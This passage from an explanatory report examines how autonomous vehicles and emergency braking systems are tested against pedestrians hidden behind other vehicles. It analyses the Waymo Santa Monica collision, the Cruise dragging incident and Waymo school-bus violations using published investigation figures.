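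In 2024, NHTSA took this trend as evidence that manufacturers could comply by 2029. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, now says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to NHTSA, preliminary tests of 2025 models show AEB still has trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the government is also speeding up approval of self-driving cars.

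IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that nearly every new American car already has some form of AEB, but this doesn't guarantee that the car will brake early enough for a hidden child. In NHTSA research with three vehicles, the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.7 m in that time. With that delay, a car that would otherwise have stopped just short of the child hits the child at about 20 km/h.

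### What the track leaves out

The late crosser comes from the far side of the road, unlike the test child, and moves more than twice as fast, at 10.8 km/h. Euro NCAP does test an adult crossing from the far side at 8 km/h, but nothing blocks the view. The protocol includes a blocked far-side view for crossing cars and motorcycles, so a pedestrian version should be practical.

The biggest difference is how early the pedestrian comes into view. If the late crosser is heading for the middle of the car's front, they appear about 0.84 seconds before impact, compared with 1.44 seconds for the test child. At 30 km/h, the car is 7.0 m away when the late crosser appears but needs 8.3 m to stop, so a car could pass the child test at every speed and still hit the late crosser.

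The track is also much less cluttered than an intersection. Euro NCAP requires a dry surface, good visibility and a plain background without shapes that resemble the dummy. Apart from the prescribed obstructions, nothing that could disturb the sensors may stand within 5 m of the car's path. These rules make runs repeatable, but they exclude a queue at a red light, a crowd at the curb and a second pedestrian in front of the first. The pedestrian dummies represent a standing adult and a standing child. No test includes a wheelchair user behind the parked cars, although a parked car's hood would hide most of that person.

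A more basic problem for self-driving cars is that the test measures only emergency braking, because the laboratory holds the car's speed to within 1 km/h until the system intervenes. A good planner would already have slowed down beside the parked cars, so a test for a self-driving car has to let the car choose its own speed.

### Simulation and recorded drives

A track team might manage a few dozen runs in a day. A simulator can run thousands, with crowds and trucks and without risk to anyone. Developers often start from a recorded drive through a real intersection and add what the recording lacks. A test set of occluded crossings could come together like this:

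1. **Select scenes.** Search the recordings for crossings where a stopped vehicle blocked part of the view. Keep some intersections out of the training data altogether.
2. **Add a pedestrian.** Place a simulated person in the hidden area and vary their speed, size and starting point.
3. **Calculate the view.** Trace lines from each sensor to points on the person's body in every frame. This gives the visible ratio and the exact moment of first visibility.
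4. **Make matched versions.** Run each scene again without the truck, and again with the truck but nobody behind it. The first version shows how many collisions are due to the blocked view, and the second reveals needless braking.
5. **Let the person meet the car.** Start the pedestrian according to the car's position and speed, as in the stricter *OnCue* tests.

Data on real hidden pedestrians is harder to collect than simulated data. A car's recording shows a hidden person only if they came into view at some point. Someone who waits behind a truck and then turns back never appears in it, so the recordings miss many hidden people and overstate how often hidden people come out. A lidar on a pole at the same intersection would record the people the car missed and correct that rate.

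A replayed recording also doesn't change when the car under test behaves differently from the recorded car. If the test car brakes earlier, its sensors should have a different view from then on, and the driver behind should react. The developer therefore has to generate new sensor data and simulate how other road users respond.

Simulated sensors can make a car look better or worse than it is. The simplest simulators skip the sensors and give the planner a list of everyone in view. The late crosser appears on the list as soon as an elbow passes the truck, whereas a real detector may need several frames. If this makes the simulated reaction 0.2 s too fast, the car seems to hit them at a lower speed than it really would. A simulator that generates camera images avoids this shortcut, but the images may have edges that are too sharp and lighting that is too even. Simulation can also make the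 car look worse. If the simulated truck is a solid box that reaches the ground, lidar pulses can't pass underneath, and the car loses the faint echoes from feet that helped Waymo's car in San Francisco.

Testers can check a simulator by repeating some track runs in it and comparing the times as well as the outcomes. Comparing outcomes alone can miss errors that cancel out, such as a simulated detector that is too quick and simulated brakes that are too weak. Euro NCAP checks simulated predictions against set acceptance criteria. If a manufacturer's simulation doesn't meet them, its predictions remain unverified.

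### What the law requires of driverless cars

The pedestrian test in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the car to avoid only an "unobstructed" pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. Leaving out hidden pedestrians is understandable, because the regulation is for roads where pedestrians aren't allowed. But approval under it doesn't show whether a car can avoid hidden pedestrians at intersections.

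The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, are broader and require the system to cope with all "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations in the area where it operates. A person coming out from in front of a stopped truck at a marked crossing is surely foreseeable. But that requirement doesn't specify how fast the car may pass the truck, so the manufacturer and the approval authority have to settle that between them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares the car with careful and competent human drivers, which leaves open what such a driver would have done.

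The United States has no federal test of how a driverless system handles hidden pedestrians, so for now developers who want to test this have to design their own. NHTSA plans to ask for comments on how to assess driverless systems with objective, repeatable tests, according to the regulatory agenda of the Office of Management and Budget, but a finished test could be years away. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency has meanwhile withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles.

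### A test plan for the late crosser

The track needs a real truck in the left lane, a traffic light and a soft dummy that runs across 1 m in front of the truck's bumper. The self-driving system drives the car and chooses its speed. The dummy's platform uses the car's position and speed to keep recalculating when to start, so a car that slows down still meets the dummy.

The team varies five things:

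- **Runner's speed:** 5, 8 or 10.8 km/h.
- **Person:** an adult, a child or a wheelchair user.
- **Distance in front of the truck:** 1 m or 3 m.
- **Gap between the truck and the car:** 0.75, 1.25 or 1.75 m.
- **Conditions:** dry by day, dry at night or wet by day.

This gives 162 combinations. The team runs all of them in simulation, then repeats the worst ten and ten others chosen at random on the track. It also adds runs with no truck, with a truck but no pedestrian, and with the dummy stopping at the truck's corner.

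In each run, the team records the car's speed when the runner first becomes visible, the speed at any impact, and these times:

1. **First visibility**, which the team calculates from the measured positions of the car, truck and dummy. Euro NCAP's position accuracy of 3 cm corresponds to about 0.01 s of running.
2. **First sensor data** that contain the runner, such as a lidar echo from an arm.
3. **First detection** above the confidence threshold. The log should keep the boxes below the threshold too.
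4. **First brake command** from the planner.
5. **First braking.** Euro NCAP finds the point where deceleration reaches 3 m/s², then goes back to where it first passed 1 m/s².

The car's log and the track equipment must share a clock, because a timing error of 0.1 s could lead testers to blame the wrong component.

Suppose the car approaches at 20 km/h and the runner appears 5 m ahead of the bumper. With braking at 7 m/s² and a total delay of 0.4 s, the car stops 0.6 m short of the runner's path. If any stage adds another 0.2 s of delay, the car hits the runner at 10 km/h. The table gives times in seconds after the runner first becomes visible.

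| Sensor data | Detection | Brake command | Braking | Result | Where the fault is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Stops | None |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 km/h | Sensing |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 km/h | Detection |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 10 km/h | Tracking, prediction or planning |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10 km/h | Brakes |

The four failures have the same impact speed but need different repairs. A late detection may come from the network or only from the threshold, and the team can tell which by checking the low-scoring boxes. When the brake command is late, the team can replay the run with the runner's true position and speed in place of the tracker's estimate. If the planner then brakes in time, the tracker's estimate caused the delay.

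A run can also fail despite perfect reaction times if the car approaches too fast, for example at 30 km/h. In that case, the error is the speed the planner set beside the truck, before the runner was visible.

One run per combination isn't enough. A camera that takes ten images per second can add up to 0.1 s to the detection time, depending on when the runner appears between two frames. At 20 km/h, the car travels 0.56 m in that time, which is almost the whole margin in the successful run. Even after ten runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 runs without a collision. For most combinations, those runs would have to come from a simulator whose timing the team has confirmed with the track runs.

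## Judging real collisions with hidden pedestrians

After a track test, engineers can look up when the dummy came into view and which stage responded late, but after a real collision the company holds nearly all of that data and outsiders have to work from a few published numbers. In Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had crossed from behind an SUV near a school. Waymo argues that the car reacted faster than an attentive person would have, while its critics argue that a careful person would already have been driving more slowly.

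### The Santa Monica collision

The fullest account, though preliminary, is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. At about 8:30 a.m., the Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. It then turned left at a stop sign onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the intersection the Waymo had just left.

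The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle and went to its front. She then crossed quickly through the gap between it and the next vehicle in the queue, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

The Waymo was passing the queue from front to back, so the Suburban stood between it and the girl. She came from the car's left and had crossed nearly its whole width when it hit her, so she must have been at least partly in view for some time, probably about a second.

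Official descriptions of the obstacle differ. NHTSA wrote in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its own investigation, that the child ran from behind a "double parked SUV", with several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo mentions only a "tall SUV" that had stopped. The NTSB says the Suburban was waiting in a queue at a stop sign. The NTSB's version is probably the most accurate, because it published five weeks after NHTSA and had video from the school and the car.

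The difference affects how much warning the car had. Double-parked cars outside a school are a strong sign that children are getting out. A queue at a stop sign is a weaker one, although a driver who had just passed the school entrance could have guessed that parents would let children out early.

The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next inferred in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was likely speeding moments earlier, but the NTSB has published no speed for the slower zone. If reacting and braking took up the last 7 m, the car had about 5 m to speed up from 15 to 17 mph. That requires an acceleration of about 1.2 m/s², which is ordinary for a car that has just turned a corner. The car could therefore have kept to both limits, though the published figures don't rule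 out speeding.

Both investigations appear to be open. In September 2026, the NTSB still listed every aspect of the crash as under investigation. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned NHTSA's investigation without reporting an outcome.

NHTSA is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. It asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's planned path and its predictions of how other people would move. It also asked how the cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply leaves out the answers, so several of the most useful facts are missing:

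| What an assessor needs | What is public | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What blocked the view | A Suburban in a queue | NTSB |
| Speed before braking | 17 mph | NTSB |
| When the girl first became visible | Nothing | – |
| When the car detected her and began to brake | "Immediately", with no times | Waymo |
| Speed at impact | Under 6 mph | Waymo |
| Speed in the 15 mph zone | Nothing | – |

### Two miles per hour

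According to Waymo, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for its car. The company says the difference demonstrates the car's safety benefit.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, replies in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison starts too late. In his view, a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before any child was visible. He considers a child appearing between stopped cars entirely predictable at school dropoff. He also questions Waymo's use of the word "suddenly", asking how else a pedestrian could come out from behind an SUV.

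By a rough calculation, a car braking from 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before reaching her. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph lowers the square by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225.

This estimate assumes that the slower car would have braked equally hard from the same point and that the girl would have moved the same way. Rounding in the published speeds doesn't change the result. Even if the true starting speed was 16.5 mph, the available reduction was 236, still more than 225.

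A slower car also covers less ground before its brakes act. The next table includes this effect, assuming braking at 7 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.4 seconds for the Waymo. With those values, the girl came into view about 6.7 m ahead, and the human driver in Waymo's model must have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo. All the figures are estimates derived from the three speeds Waymo published.

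| Approach speed | Waymo car, 0.4 s reaction | Attentive human, 0.7 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits at 22 mph | Hits at 25 mph |
| 20 mph | Hits at 14 mph | Hits at 19 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits at 6 mph | Hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | Hits at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops | Stops |

The assumptions are at least plausible. Under them, the girl was visible for 1.1 seconds before impact. If the car passed 1 m from the Suburban, she covered about 2.7 m in that time, an average of 2.5 m/s, which is a reasonable speed for a running child.

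In this estimate, the Waymo approaching at 20 mph would have hit the girl about as hard as the modelled human did from 17 mph, so its faster reaction had about the same effect as approaching 3 mph slower. Slowing down may have helped more than the table shows, because she had almost cleared the front of the car. A car that arrived a quarter of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

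Koopman's careful driver would have had to pass the queue at about 13 mph, roughly half the speed limit, to avoid the collision. That seems a reasonable speed beside a line of cars outside a school, but nobody seems to have published how fast people drive there. Measuring the speeds of a few hundred drivers on 24th Street at drop-off time would show this. If most attentive drivers pass at 20 mph, Waymo's comparison overstates how well a human would have done, but if they slow to 12 mph, Koopman is right about this collision.

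Part of Koopman's criticism fits the evidence less well. He contrasts the careful human with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit", but this car was travelling 8 mph below the limit. It had just turned the corner, though, so it may have been accelerating towards 25 mph rather than driving cautiously. Koopman acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether Waymo's cars adapted to the scene, and he doesn't credit the company with caution it hasn't claimed.

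A record of the car's speed over those last seconds would distinguish between the two explanations. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, says Waymo should release the video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. If her head was visible through the Suburban's windows, or her feet were visible underneath it, the car had an earlier chance to react than Waymo's account suggests.

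### Why NIEON cannot settle the dispute

Waymo attributes the 14 mph figure to its "peer-reviewed model". Koopman likens Waymo's reasoning to NIEON, a reference driver model that the company published in 2022 and named for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe this driver as always attentive, unlike any real human driver. The model estimates when this driver would respond to another road user's unexpected action, and how they would then brake or steer.

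Scanlon and colleagues divide safe driving into two parts. Conflict avoidance means driving so that an emergency doesn't arise, and their examples include obeying the speed limit and "managing occlusions". Collision avoidance means braking or steering hard once the emergency has begun. NIEON covers only collision avoidance. Each simulation keeps everything the Waymo car did before the conflict, including its speed, and models how a human would respond from that point.

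This is a sensible way to compare reactions, since both drivers face the same emergency, but it leaves out the choice of approach speed, which is what Koopman criticises. If the 14 mph came from NIEON, the modelled human approached the girl at 17 mph because the Waymo did. If the Waymo had been travelling at 25 mph, the modelled human would have been too. By the estimates above, the Waymo would then have hit her at 22 mph and the modelled human at 25 mph. Waymo could still have reported a better result than an attentive human, even though the collision would have been far more dangerous.

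The same limit applies to the paper's results. Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo system in place of the driver who had to respond. It avoided a collision in 12 of the 16 conflicts it entered, while NIEON, starting from the same speeds and positions, avoided one in 10. The Waymo system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. These figures are good evidence that Waymo's system reacts well in an emergency, but they don't show whether a cautious human would have entered fewer than 16 conflicts.

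In 2026, Waymo introduced a more ambitious model, the Reference Driver (ReD), developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that people act to minimize surprise. The simulated driver repeatedly updates its estimates of what others intend to do, then brakes, swerves or does both. Waymo says ReD can also represent "proactive avoidance", in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict.

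NIEON lacks that ability. To apply it to the Santa Monica collision, researchers would have to start the simulation well before the girl appeared and include the queue, the school and the other children in the modelled driver's input. The driver would then choose a speed for passing the Suburban. The result would depend heavily on the probability that the model's developers assigned to a child coming out. Neither they nor the designers of occlusion-aware planners know that probability.

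Waymo's announcement describes ReD as a benchmark for avoiding crashes and gives no result for Santa Monica. If Waymo again starts the model at the moment of conflict, ReD will have the same limitation as NIEON. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so university researchers could run the longer simulation themselves, but they would still need the video or a good reconstruction of the scene.

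### The woman under the Cruise car

In Santa Monica, another vehicle blocked the view, but in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a self-driving car's own body hid the person. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

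Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say in *Rise of the machines* that the dragging likely injured her further. They write that this crash and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes.

The engineering firm Exponent examined the crash for Cruise's outside lawyers, who published the findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible in the wide-angle camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified them as part of a person or began tracking them. It also miscalculated her position at impact and treated the crash as a collision with the side of the car. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, but it should have stayed where it was after hitting a person with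 its front.

The visible ratio helps explain why the car failed to track her. A person's feet and lower legs make up roughly a quarter of their height, so the ratio was probably about 0.25 or lower, which is heavy occlusion on any of the benchmarks. Her legs also lay at road level against the car's bodywork, whereas nearly everyone in a training dataset is upright. In these conditions, a brief detection has little chance of becoming a track.

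Better detection would help, but it is safer for a driverless car that has hit a person to stay still until someone at the scene, or a remote operator with an adequate view, confirms where the person is. The car's failure to detect the person is no evidence that they are clear of the wheels, because they are most likely to be where its sensors have the poorest coverage. A human driver who felt the impact would normally get out and look. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

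The case also shows why the first account of a crash needs checking. Cruise's early report to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Anyone judging the crash from that report would have considered only the first impact, which another driver had largely caused. NHTSA's investigation of the Santa Monica collision covers what the Waymo did before and after the impact. The NTSB found that the car came to rest almost immediately.

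### Stopped school buses

A school bus hides children just as a truck does, but the law simplifies the decision. When a bus in Texas stops with its red lights flashing, other drivers must stop and stay stopped, whether or not they can see a child. A self-driving car therefore only has to recognise the bus and its signals and then wait, without needing to detect anyone or estimate the chance that someone will step out.

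Waymo's cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Claims Journal reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and that public schools in Atlanta documented six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

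The district asked Waymo to stop operating when students were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to, and whether it had a software fix.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The company had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly slowed or stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road. So the cars could detect the bus and still break the rule, because clearing the road took precedence over waiting.

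Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company says in its recall report that no collisions occurred and that the pedestrian-detection sensors remained fully functional as the cars drove past. Working sensors offer little reassurance, because the law requires drivers to wait for a reason that still applies: nobody can rely on seeing a child who comes around a bus.

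A case from January 2026 had another cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a bus had stopped in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out.

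Five human drivers also passed that bus. Three of them used the lane between the bus and the Waymo, where their cars could have hidden a child from the Waymo. The incident shows a weakness in using people as a backup for perception, because the car had already stopped, which was safe and legal, and the remote agent's mistake set it moving again. A safer design would let a remote agent keep the car stationary but require stronger evidence, such as folded stop arms in the camera image, before the car passed a bus.

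On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. It hasn't yet established why the later violations occurred. The January case suggests that at least some of them may have had a different cause from the fault the recall addressed.

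St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That would be an improvement, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it, and schools were closed for part of the period. Waymo has also said that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman disputes this, saying the available data suggest Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse. A fair comparison would need the number of violations by each group and the number of stopped buses each encountered.

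### What fleet injury rates leave out

Waymo's overall record with pedestrians is very good, which these individual cases don't show. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian in 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, compared with 93 expected at the average human rate, a reduction of 93%. That is about one such crash in 39 million miles, compared with one in 2.9 million for human drivers. Quartz (2026) reported the same percentage reduction for the period through March, after about 220 million miles.

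The human rate comes from police reports in the cities where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The company also raises it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this increase, the expected number would be about 63, and the reduction would still be 89%.

Seven is a small number, so chance could have affected it. A fleet that averaged anywhere from about 3 to 14 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had 7. Relative to 93, that range means a reduction of 84% to 97%. Even an 84% reduction is a large improvement on the average human driver, but that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it is an easier standard than the careful driver in Koopman's argument.

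Independent work is consistent with this result. Teoh and colleagues, two of whom work at IIHS, read descriptions of reported crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's driverless cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. This figure covers all kinds of crashes, most without a pedestrian, so it can't directly confirm the 93% figure.

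Neither comparison separates hidden pedestrians from visible ones. If a blocked view plays a part in 13% of pedestrian crashes in Waymo's cities, the figure from American police records, about 12 of the 93 expected crashes would have involved a hidden pedestrian. If the view was blocked in all 7 of Waymo's crashes, the reduction for hidden pedestrians would be only 42%, and a difference between 12 and 7 could easily be chance. If the share is instead 51%, the highest estimate from studies of human crashes, about 47 of the expected crashes would have involved a hidden pedestrian, and the reduction would be at least 85%.

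| Share of expected crashes with a blocked view | Expected for human drivers | Reduction if all 7 Waymo crashes had a blocked view | Reduction if none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12 | 42% | 100% |
| 51% | 47 | 85% | 100% |

The true figure could be anywhere in these ranges, though there is some reason to expect a smaller benefit for hidden pedestrians than for visible ones. A self-driving car's constant attention gives it the greatest advantage over a distracted driver when the pedestrian is in plain view. When nobody can see the pedestrian until the last second, the car's remaining advantages are a faster reaction and any caution already built into its driving plan.

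Injury rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't hurt anyone. They don't include the school-bus violations, which caused no collisions, or a car passing a hidden child half a second before the child runs out. They also count a minor injury at 6 mph the same as one at 14 mph, although Waymo publishes a separate rate for serious injuries, which was 95% below the human average.

Researchers could fill part of the gap with existing reports. Companies must send NHTSA a description of each crash that meets its reporting rules, and Teoh and colleagues coded those descriptions for crash type, whether the self-driving car was the main contributor and several other features. Researchers could also code whether something blocked the view, as long as the company mentioned it. But Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every description by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. NHTSA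 would get more reliable data by requiring companies to include in each pedestrian report how long before impact the person first became visible and how fast the car was going at that moment.
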